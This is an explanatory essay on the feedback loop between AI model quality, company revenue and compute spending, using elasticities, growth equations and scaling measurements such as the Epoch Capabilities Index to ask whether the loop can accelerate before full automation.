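# The AI revenue–compute loop: how better models, higher revenue and more compute feed each other before full automation

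## What the loop is and how its parts connect

The revenue–compute loop is a cycle in the artificial intelligence (AI) business. A company that builds a better model earns more revenue, spends it on more computing power ("compute"), and uses that compute to build an even better model. Compute comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. A company needs it both to train a model, which means creating it from data, and to run the finished model each time a customer uses it.

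*An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026), calls the cycle the "compute feedback loop". Both write for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), calls it a "flywheel", in which revenue pays for the next wave of compute.

Few people doubt that the loop exists, but it is unclear how strong it is while people still do most of the world's paid work. It may be strong enough to accelerate AI progress, with each round bringing a larger proportional gain than the last. Or progress may settle into a steadier pace or slow down, because customers will pay only so much, extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, and data centres take years to build.

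### Once round the loop

When a company releases a model that can write larger pieces of software than its predecessor could, new customers may sign up, existing ones may use it for more work, and some may move to more expensive subscriptions. One explanation You and Bye offer for the jump in AI revenue in 2026 is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, had crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025.

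Some of the extra revenue comes from diffusion, the spread of existing models to more users and uses, rather than from better models. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. But diffusion slows after a few years, so for revenue to keep growing fast, each new level of capability would have to start a new round of adoption.

The developer also receives only part of the value its model creates. If a law firm saves $1,000 of staff time on a job and pays $100 for the model's work, the developer's capture share is 10%. Rivals can push that share down even if the model doesn't get worse. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". That is one executive's opinion, but it suggests that competition could weaken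 the loop by reducing the revenue available for compute.

In the next step, AI companies spend money on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company's reinvestment ratio is its compute spending divided by its revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a $12 billion compute bill has a ratio of 1.2 and needs at least $2 billion from other sources. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funds.

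Revenue pays part of the cost directly and also helps attract this outside money, because investors look at revenue when they decide how much to put in. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are likely to prefer scaling up in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and checking the returns before continuing.

The lead time is the delay between deciding to buy or build compute and first using it. It can be short when a company rents capacity that already exists. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its rival xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The deal gave Anthropic more compute but didn't add to the industry's total. Increasing that total requires new chips, buildings and power supplies, which companies have to plan years ahead. A single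 company can therefore go round the loop faster than the whole industry can, as long as it can take over compute from others.

The company uses the new compute to make its next model. The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, takes only part of it. Researchers need experimental compute for their trials, and running finished models takes inference compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Better algorithms also let the company do more with the same chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling the chips and halving the computation needed for the same result quadruples effective compute.

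### More copies and a better model

A company can use new compute to raise revenue in two ways. It can run more copies of its existing model to serve more customers (the quantity channel), and it can train a better model, so that each copy does more or better work (the quality channel).

Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* shows how compute for training a model and compute for running it combine. If a company that splits its compute equally between the two doubles the compute for running, it can run twice as many copies and get twice the work done. If it doubles the training compute as well, each copy becomes about twice as productive, according to Epoch AI's rough and uncertain estimate of how one kind of compute substitutes for the other. Doubling total compute therefore raises output about fourfold. This holds only over a limited range, because beyond some point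 more training stops helping with a given task.

The loop would be very powerful if revenue rose in proportion to output, but the example ignores price effects. A company that quadruples its output but has to cut its price by three quarters to sell it all earns the same revenue as before. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, so customers would have to buy five times as much of it to keep revenue from that model level.

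The quantity channel works best when customers are waiting for capacity. According to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), new capacity is a reason to expect rapid growth in sales if a shortage of compute is what limits paying demand. Friar believes OpenAI was in that position, and notes that its compute and revenue both grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. This parallel growth doesn't establish that compute was limiting sales, because a company that spends a steady share of its revenue on compute would show the same pattern even if no customer had ever had to wait.

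### Run rate, elasticity and loop gain

AI companies usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue, often one month's, multiplied up to a year. When revenue is growing quickly, the run rate is much higher than the year's actual revenue. A company that earns $100 million in January and 10% more each month after that would earn about $285 million in December. Its run rate would then be $3.4 billion, but its revenue for the year would be only $2.1 billion. OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. The company gave a run rate of more than $20 billion for 2025, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue for that year at $13.07 billion, based on accounts that reached the press. A reinvestment ratio calculated from the run rate would therefore be too low. Where only run rates are public, researchers can estimate a year's revenue by fitting a growth curve to them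 and adding up the months, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more compute brings 0.5% more revenue, the elasticity of revenue to compute is 0.5. For large changes, a constant elasticity works as an exponent. At an elasticity of 0.5, four times the compute brings twice the revenue, because 4^0.5 = 2.

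The product of the elasticities around a loop is the loop gain. Here is an invented case. A company spends a fixed share of its revenue on renting compute, at constant prices. The elasticity of model quality to compute is 0.5 and the elasticity of revenue to quality is 1.5. Compute moves one for one with revenue, so the last elasticity is 1, and the loop gain is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75. Now give the company four times the compute it had. Quality doubles, revenue rises 2.8-fold, and so does the compute for the next round. The round after that brings a 2.2-fold rise. Compute keeps growing, but at a falling rate. The outcome changes if customers respond more strongly to quality:

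| Elasticity of revenue to quality | Loop gain | Growth of compute in successive rounds | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4×, 2.8×, 2.2×, 1.8× | slowing |
| 2 | 1 | 4×, 4×, 4×, 4× | exponential |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 4×, 5.7×, 8.7×, 15× | accelerating |

The table covers only the quality channel. When the loop has several routes, Cunningham and colleagues add the routes' products together in the simplest case, so a working quantity channel would raise the gain in every row. How quality is measured doesn't affect the gain, because quality appears once as a result and once as a cause.

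### Why a loop need not accelerate

In everyday speech, people often confuse exponential growth (the middle row) with acceleration. A quantity that doubles every year adds more each year than the year before, but its growth rate stays the same. Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. ECI scores have risen roughly log-linearly with compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the score therefore rises by about the same amount every two years. For compute alone to make the score rise faster, compute's percentage growth rate has to increase.

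A feedback loop can run for decades without producing "self-sustaining acceleration", a term Cunningham and colleagues reserve for growth that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. They point out that most technologies have feedback of some kind. In industries from farming to semiconductors, earlier discoveries help with later ones, but so weakly that steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

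Past growth alone cannot show whether AI meets this condition, because the industry also gets a great deal of help from outside the loop. Investors add money, companies hire more researchers, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. With enough of that help, compute can grow at a rising rate for a few years even if the loop gain is below one. Even if the gain is above one, the take-off may be temporary, because elasticities can fall as the easy improvements run out.

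### Two neighbouring loops, and what full automation would change

In the research loop, better models speed up AI research, and the discoveries improve the next models even if compute does not grow. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates takes about three months, compared with years for building a new chip factory. The loop still uses compute that revenue helps pay for. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that the research loop is its core business plan, and counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments.

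In the economy-wide loop, AI takes over work in every industry, total output rises, and part of the extra output goes into more chips, machines and AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop and the revenue–compute loop with the same equations, in which "output" can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. The company's loop can be strong while GDP hardly grows.

Full automation is when AI can do essentially all economically useful work. Much of the writing on AI feedback concerns what happens at or near that point. Forethought considers feedback loops in which AI systems do all AI research, then all chip design, and finally robots build and run the chip factories. It estimates that the last loop has about an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. After its example of copies and quality, Epoch AI also considers an economy in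 which AIs make the chips and all output goes into more chips.

Before full automation, an AI company has to find customers, and those customers are people and firms with limited budgets. The total wages paid to human workers are a natural yardstick for those budgets, since a firm has little reason to pay more for AI than for the labour it replaces. People also still build the data centres. A fully automated economy doesn't depend on finding customers or on human builders, so its high odds of acceleration can't be assumed to apply to the years before it. Those years include the period of partial automation, even if AI does most programming by then.

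### Acceleration or a revenue-capped pace

In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that more spending buys steady, predictable gains in intelligence and that the value of each further gain grows "super-exponentially". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. In terms of the loop, he is claiming that a high elasticity of revenue to quality makes up for a low elasticity of quality to compute. Altman has an interest in investors believing this, but revenue growth so far is consistent with it. By You and Bye's count, the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew faster in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025, which was already a record year.

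An opposing view is that revenue limits the pace, and that AI companies will grow very fast at first and then more slowly, as big technology firms did before them. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* relied in 2025 on the tendency of such growth to slow as revenues rise. The figures for 2026 are evidence against an early slowdown but tell us little about a later one, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. They do not treat this as a forecast. Either the growth slows before then or the economy changes dramatically.

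The most disputed link is the one from better models to revenue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough with scale to justify the expense, which it has so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut their investments if these fail to produce revenue. Training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

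The link from compute to better models is less disputed, since both sides accept that steady gains need exponentially growing resources. Some sceptics, though, doubt even that the gains will be steady. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov expects natural text for training to run out around the end of the decade. He expects that funding will also become unable to sustain the present pace at about that time, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

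The link from revenue to compute could fail even if customers keep paying. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves them a few years to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of that compute. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth a year would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

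## Growth models: when the loop speeds up and when it slows

The disputes over individual links matter because together the links determine the loop gain, and a simple growth model shows how much depends on it. Let K be the compute a company owns, counted so that K = 1 at the start. Suppose that revenue depends only on K, and that the company spends a fixed multiple of its revenue on more chips, at constant prices. Then

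dK/dt = aK^η

The left-hand side is the compute the company adds per year. The exponent η (eta) is the loop gain, and the constant a sets the initial pace. A company with chips worth $10 billion that starts by spending $11 billion a year on new ones has a = 1.1. This company keeps the chips it buys, while the one in the earlier example rented all its compute again each round. In both cases, the dividing line between a loop that speeds up and one that slows is a gain of one.

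### Three values of the loop gain

Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate, aK^(η − 1). At η = 1 this is simply a, however large the company becomes. Below one the growth rate falls as K rises, and above one it climbs. With a = 1.1, K develops like this:

| Time | Loop gain 0.5 | Loop gain 1 | Loop gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 4.4 | 9.0 | 18 |
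| 3 years | 7.0 | 27 | 220 |
| 4 years | 10 | 81 | 40,000 |

At a gain of 1.2, compute in the equation becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that growth of this type can become infinite in finite time only if the exponent is above one, and gives a formula for the latest possible date, which here is 1/(a(η − 1)) = 1/(1.1 × 0.2) years. No company can own infinite compute, so some limit outside the equation must have slowed growth by then. The paper considers electricity, cooling and memory bandwidth as possible limits.

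The constant a affects how fast compute grows, but not whether growth speeds up or slows down. If investors add a dollar for every dollar of revenue the company spends, a doubles and compute grows faster at every gain, but growth in a loop with a gain of 0.5 still slows down. In the diverging case, halving a delays the divergence to about nine years.

Chips also fail or become obsolete. If the company in the 0.5 column loses a fifth of its chips each year, it stops growing once K reaches about 30, because all its new chips are then replacements. Losses also matter when the gain is above one. Jafari and colleagues include them in an equation for reinvested capital and find that a company must start above a certain size before its growth can run away.

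Without losses, compute at a gain of 0.5 grows roughly with the square of time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* considers slower-than-exponential growth like this and points out that the gap in compute between the leading models and cheaper ones could then shrink. That would probably make it easier for customers to switch to a cheaper model, which would weaken the loop further.

### Selling more and selling something better

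Both the quantity channel and the quality channel contribute to the loop gain. For the quantity channel, let e be the elasticity of demand, so that a 1% price cut leads customers to buy about e% more. To sell Q units, the company must charge a price proportional to Q^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to Q^(1 − 1/e).

| Demand elasticity e | Exponent 1 − 1/e | Effect on revenue of selling twice as much |
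|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | +74% |
| 2 | 0.5 | +41% |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | −26% |

For the quality channel, let m be the percentage by which revenue rises when the company trains with 1% more compute and sells the same quantity of a better model. If the company keeps the same split of compute between training and running models, then η = (1 − 1/e) + m, and the loop accelerates only if m is greater than 1/e. At a demand elasticity (e) of 5, m has to exceed 0.2, which may not be hard to achieve. At an elasticity of 1, m has to exceed 1 because selling more adds no revenue.

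Epoch AI estimates that doubling total compute yields about four times the work, so work grows as K². If customers care only about how much work they get, revenue grows as K^(2(1 − 1/e)), and the gain is above one when the elasticity e is above 2. The estimate assumes that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in running compute. If it replaces only about a threefold increase, work grows as K^1.5 and the elasticity has to be above 3. Epoch AI calls this exchange rate the crucial parameter in its argument.

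A company that maximises profit limits the quantity channel, because it cuts its price to sell more only while the extra revenue covers the extra cost of running the model. At the point where it stops, 1 − 1/e equals the running cost as a fraction of the price, where e is the price elasticity of demand. If running the model costs 40% of the price, 1% more sales bring 0.4% more revenue, all of which goes on the compute needed to serve them. More capacity therefore leaves more money for training only if the company had too little capacity to reach this point. Companies that price for growth rather than present profit may sell well beyond it, but they lose money on the extra sales.

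### One company and the whole industry

When one company cuts its price, it takes customers from its rivals and attracts new ones. A standard formula for the elasticity of demand it faces is e = σ(1 − s) + Es, where s is the company's share of industry revenue, σ (sigma) measures how readily customers switch between sellers, and E is the elasticity of demand for the industry as a whole.

If σ = 5 and E = 1, a company with a tenth of the market faces an elasticity of 4.6, and doubling the quantity it sells raises its revenue by 72%. With half the market, it faces an elasticity of 3 and the gain is 59%. With the whole market, it gains nothing. Small companies also gain no revenue if they all add compute and cut their prices together, because none of them gains share and each faces the industry's elasticity of 1.

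The available estimates suggest that this elasticity is low, at least in the short run. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report preliminary short-run estimates just above one. They see limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. Customers switching between sellers push such estimates up, so the elasticity for the whole industry is probably lower.

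*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between companies' models. That figure is hard to reconcile with profit-seeking companies, because a seller facing it could raise its price, earn more and run fewer chips. The estimate may be too low because expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall, though it finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models. Elasticity could still be much higher over several years, since businesses need time to find new uses for cheaper AI.

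Better models also raise revenue more for one company than for the industry. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a lead of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. Rivals' newer models take roughly four-fifths of the share that a leading model loses in its first year. A company that pulls ahead can gain a lot of revenue from its rivals, at least among customers who can switch as easily as OpenRouter's do. If every company improves at the same pace, these gains cancel out, and industry revenue rises only if better models draw in new customers or lead existing ones to spend more.

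Similarly, one company can usually buy more compute at about the going price, but if the whole industry tries to buy more, chip prices are likely to rise. Suppose chipmakers supply 4% more chips when the price rises 1%. Then 1% more industry spending buys only 0.8% more compute, and the industry's loop gain is a fifth smaller than at constant prices. A leading company can therefore have a loop gain above one while the industry's is below one, but its gain will fall as it runs out of rivals to overtake.

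### How a weak loop amplifies outside progress

So far, nothing improves except through the company's own spending. In reality, algorithms get better and chips deliver more compute per dollar. Let algorithmic efficiency grow at rate g_A, and let φ (phi) be the percentage by which revenue rises when efficiency improves by 1%. Let compute per dollar grow at rate q. Each year, outside progress now pushes compute's growth rate up, while the growth of K itself pulls it down if η is below one. The two balance when compute grows at the rate

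(φg_A + q)/(1 − η)

The rates in this formula are continuous, so a yearly tripling counts as 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Cunningham and colleagues use a yearly tripling for algorithmic efficiency. For chips, an improvement of 30% a year gives q = 0.26. If φ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Loop gain | Multiplier 1/(1 − η) | Yearly growth of compute |
|---|---|---|
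| 0 | 1 | 1.8× |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3× |
| 0.75 | 4 | 11× |

A loop gain of 0.5 is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but it doubles the continuous growth rate. Compute then grows 3.3-fold a year, equal to the growth in the world's AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The exact match is an accident of the chosen φ, but the example shows that compute can grow this fast for many years with a loop gain well below one. If better algorithms help training and running models equally, φ is as large as η, and a gain of about 0.4 is enough. If outside investment also grows faster than revenue, an even smaller gain is enough.

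A company that starts out growing faster or slower than its steady pace gradually returns to that pace. In this example, a small gap halves about every 14 months. A burst of unusually fast growth can therefore last a year or two even when the gain is well below one.

The loop can only amplify progress from outside it. If algorithms and chips both stopped improving, within two years the compute growth of the company with a gain of 0.5 would slow from 3.3-fold to about 1.7-fold a year. If algorithms began to improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, its compute growth would eventually rise to 6.3-fold a year. AI that speeds up research on algorithms would therefore also make compute grow faster, even if the revenue–compute loop could not accelerate by itself.

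### Adding the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine research and revenue in one condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It applies a general result from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, who find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. With simpler letters than the original, the condition is

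rc/(1 − d) + y(t + u) + yc(x + i)/(1 − d) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity:

| Letter | Effect of a 1% increase in … | … on |
|---|---|---|
| r | AI capability | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| c | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| d | algorithmic efficiency already reached | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| y | AI capability | output |
| t, u | training compute (t), data (u) | AI capability |
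| x, i | experimental compute (x), inference compute for research (i) | the pace of algorithmic improvement |

The expression rc/(1 − d) represents the research loop. If each discovery makes the next one harder, d is negative and the research loop contributes less.

The expression y(t + u) represents the revenue–compute loop, in which output pays for both training compute and data. It does not include algorithms. If y(t + u) alone exceeded one, progress would accelerate even if AI systems contributed nothing to research.

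The remaining expression, yc(x + i)/(1 − d), connects the two loops. Output pays for experiments and running AI researchers, whose discoveries improve the algorithms. Better algorithms then raise capability and output.

As an invented example, suppose r is 0.3, c and t are both 0.5, u is 0.1, d is zero, and x and i add up to 0.4. If y is 1, the research loop contributes 0.15, the revenue–compute loop 0.60 and the connecting route 0.20. The total is 0.95, just below the one needed for acceleration. If y is 1.2, the total is 1.11. Neither loop alone comes close to one, and the research loop's contribution looks almost negligible, but removing it would bring the total back below one.

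Cunningham and colleagues let output stand for either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. But their condition has no term for the quantity channel (running more copies of a model for paying customers), so it may understate the gain for a single firm.

The condition also assumes that inputs accumulate one-for-one with output. If revenue rises by 1%, the company adds 1% more training compute, data, experimental compute and inference compute each year than it otherwise would. That requires a constant reinvestment ratio and constant prices. If 1% more revenue buys only 0.8% more of each input, as in the example of rising chip prices, the total of 1.11 falls to 0.92 and the acceleration disappears.

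Investors could push the result the other way if they increased funding more than proportionally when a model improved. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money in the leading companies' budgets comes from investors who expect future revenue, rather than from current revenue. They suggest that output could instead stand for a company's whole budget, so that the elasticity y would measure how much extra money a better model attracts from customers and investors together. This version is probably closer to how AI companies work today, but it makes the loop depend on beliefs about future revenue, which can change much faster than revenue itself.

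### How much a profit-seeking company would spend on training

If a company can borrow or raise money, its past revenue doesn't limit its next training run. The company has to decide whether a larger run would pay for itself. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models this decision for large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots.

In their model, a single company with no rivals chooses how large a model to train, how much data to train it on, and how many tokens (small pieces of text) to sell. Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is of no use to them, so a better model attracts more customers and can command a higher price. The price also falls in a straight line as the company sells more tokens. Profit is revenue minus the cost of computation:

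profit = price × tokens sold − (training computation + running computation)/(computation per dollar)

The computation needed to train a model is proportional to its size times the amount of training data, and the computation needed to run it is proportional to its size times the number of tokens sold. For a given model, the company sells tokens until one more would add less revenue than it costs to produce. A better model raises both the most profitable price and the most profitable quantity, so profit before training costs grows with the square of the difference between what customers will pay per token and what a token costs to produce. But training costs rise roughly with the square of model size, because size and data have to grow together. Each increase in size also improves quality by less than the one before, so at some point a larger training run adds more to training costs than to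 profit before those costs.

Hao and Merrill then derive upper limits on how much a developer can profitably spend on training as chips improve. If data is plentiful, the limit rises with the amount of computation a dollar buys, at a rate that depends on how much more customers will pay for better quality. If what they will pay grows with the logarithm of quality, so that each doubling of quality adds the same amount, a 37% improvement in hardware allows up to 37% more spending on training. If it grows in proportion to quality, the same improvement allows up to 80% more.

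The prediction reverses if the company has already used all the available data. The best model size is then fixed, so better chips only make the same training run cheaper. A 37% improvement in hardware cuts profitable training spending by 27%. Revenue might keep growing, but the company would have no good reason to spend it on larger training runs.

Better algorithms can also raise or lower spending. Methods that extract more from each piece of data make larger models worthwhile, so the company invests more. In the logarithmic case, methods that achieve the same quality with a smaller model reduce how much the company can profitably spend on training.

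In this model, training spending grows only if efficiency or the supply of data does. A company whose chips, algorithms and data stayed the same would choose the same size of training run each time, however much the last one had earned. This is close to a weak loop that amplifies outside progress. But the result follows partly from Hao and Merrill's assumptions. They assume that what customers will pay can't grow faster than quality, and they leave out competition and any contribution of AI to its own improvement. Competition could make a company spend more, to avoid losing customers to a better model, or less, because rivals would soon take the revenue from whatever it trained.

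Hao and Merrill also conclude that training is growing too fast to be profitable in the logarithmic case, but they compare growth in computation with a limit on growth in spending. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the limit is a 4.1-fold increase in dollars. If hardware improves by 37% a year, five times the computation costs only about 3.6 times as much, which is within the limit. Their comparison therefore doesn't show overspending in the logarithmic case, though spending within the limit isn't necessarily profitable. If the supply of data has stopped growing, the error doesn't matter, because profitable spending would be falling while actual spending rises.

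### Unknown and changing elasticities

In all of these models, whether the loop accelerates depends on the values of the elasticities. The back-of-the-envelope calibration by Cunningham and colleagues covers only the research loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Including revenue would require estimating five more elasticities, which they leave to future work. Modest uncertainty about each elasticity is enough to make it unclear whether the loop accelerates. For example, if the elasticity of revenue to capability is between 1 and 3, and that of capability to training compute is between 0.2 and 0.5, their product could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5.

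Jafari and colleagues propose measuring the exponent directly, by checking whether yearly improvement rises more than proportionally with the level already reached. For compute, this would mean plotting the logarithm of yearly additions against the logarithm of the total and measuring the slope. Progress from outside the loop can distort the result. The company with a loop gain of 0.5 and steady 3.3-fold growth adds compute each year in proportion to what it already has, so the slope is one. To recover the true gain, researchers would have to separate out the contributions of better algorithms, cheaper chips and new investors.

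Elasticities can also change as a company grows. Suppose the price starts at $10 and falls by $1 for each unit sold, a straight-line demand curve like the one Hao and Merrill assume. At one unit, the demand elasticity is 9, and selling more raises revenue strongly. At five units, it has fallen to 1, and further sales reduce revenue. A more capable model could shift the whole line up and restore a high elasticity.

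Research can slow down in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of a system until a part it cannot improve limits the whole system. Software that runs at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. But they believe the effect of AI capability on research has been growing, which would strengthen the research loop.

A company could therefore pass the test for acceleration and still slow down soon afterwards. For example, the company with a loop gain of 1.2 reaches ten times its original compute after 20 months. If the gain then drops to 0.5 because the most eager customers have already bought, three years after the drop the company has about 130 times its original compute and is growing by roughly 60% a year. If the gain had stayed at 1.2, its compute would have become infinite by then, but the two paths are identical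 for the first 20 months.

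## Scaling measurements: what ten times more compute buys

Researchers have measured the elasticity of a model's capability with respect to its training compute for longer than any other elasticity in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider it the best-measured part of their calibration. Capability rises predictably each time compute multiplies, but how much revenue each rise appears to bring depends on the scale used to measure capability.

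### Loss curves

To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models by the same method but with different amounts of compute. They then measure each model's "loss" on text it did not see in training. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the losses lie close to a straight line, which researchers can extend to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

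In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential curves relating a language model's loss to its training compute. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, so halving it would take about a million times more compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these results, finding that developers should increase model size and training data together. They also separated out the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* calculates from their curve that halving the rest of the loss takes about 90 times more compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has called the combination of such poor-looking returns and rapid progress a "scaling paradox".

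Loss is a poor measure of useful work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* links the two with a simplified calculation. If a task requires T tokens and all of them must be correct, the chance of success is about e^(−LT), where L is the removable loss per token. By this calculation, a model that completes a task half the time would succeed 71% of the time with 90 times more compute, and 84% with 8,100 times more.

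Real progress has been much faster. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 90-fold increase takes nearly three years, and Epoch AI finds that models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years. Over the same period, developers were also improving their data, algorithms and later stages of training, all of which a loss curve holds fixed.

### From compute to ECI points

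The ECI can remain useful longer than any single benchmark. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind and which they describe as an early attempt. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and adjusts these values until S-shaped curves match the known scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum.

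Cunningham and colleagues regress ECI scores on the natural logarithm of training compute and get a slope of about 6.5, which works out to 4.5 points per doubling of compute and 15 points per tenfold increase. By their figures, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8, and one point separates Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7. The relationship has stayed close to log-linear over many orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI (2025), the index can compare leading models with models that had 100,000 times less training compute.

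The 15-point estimate may be too high, because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, and a regression on compute alone attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. In the extreme case, where every developer's compute grows fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency triples, ten times more compute would add only about 9 points. The bias is probably smaller than that, because developers release small and large models at the same time, which helps separate the two effects.

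The yearly trend gives a rough check on the slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If compute grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 15-fold, and the score should have risen by almost 18 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would predict a rise of 25 points. A slope of 8 to 12 points would fit these growth rates better, or the training compute of the leading models may have grown less than fivefold a year. It is hard to tell which, because data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. A comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the shortage is worst for recent closed models, whose developers keep the figures private.

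In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the aim was to get better estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. A change of that size hardly affects the slope. Even if scores at the two ends of a 30-point range moved one point in opposite directions, ten times more compute would raise the score by 14 or 16 points instead of 15.

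Some individual ECI scores may be less reliable because they depend on how perfect results are handled (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). A perfect result puts no upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability, so the value used to replace it can matter. This probably affects the strongest models most. Their training compute is mostly secret, so this is a bigger problem for the yearly trend than for the compute slope.

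### Why the loop might limit itself

The main argument that the loop must fade is based on log-linear scaling. If every 15-point gain takes ten times more compute, then at constant prices each gain costs ten times as much as the one before. Unless revenue also rises tenfold with each gain, it falls further and further behind the cost of the next model.

Suppose a company has a model with an ECI score of 150 that cost $1 billion to train, and revenue of $10 billion a year. Chips and algorithms do not improve. The table shows three possible responses from customers:

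| ECI score | Cost of training | Revenue if each step adds $10 billion | Revenue if each step triples it | Revenue if each step multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 165 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| 180 | $100 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion | $1 trillion |
| 195 | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $270 billion | $10 trillion |

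In the column where revenue triples with each new model, the loop gain is 0.48, and by a score of 180 the training run costs more than the company earns in a year. Progress continues, but if the company spends a fixed share of revenue on chips and keeps them, each step takes about 3.3 times as long as the last.

Better chips and algorithms greatly reduce the cost of these gains. If compute per dollar rises by 30% and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same money buys 3.9 times more effective compute each year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, a company with a flat training budget would gain about 9 points a year. After two years, the step from 150 to 165 would cost about $660 million instead of $10 billion.

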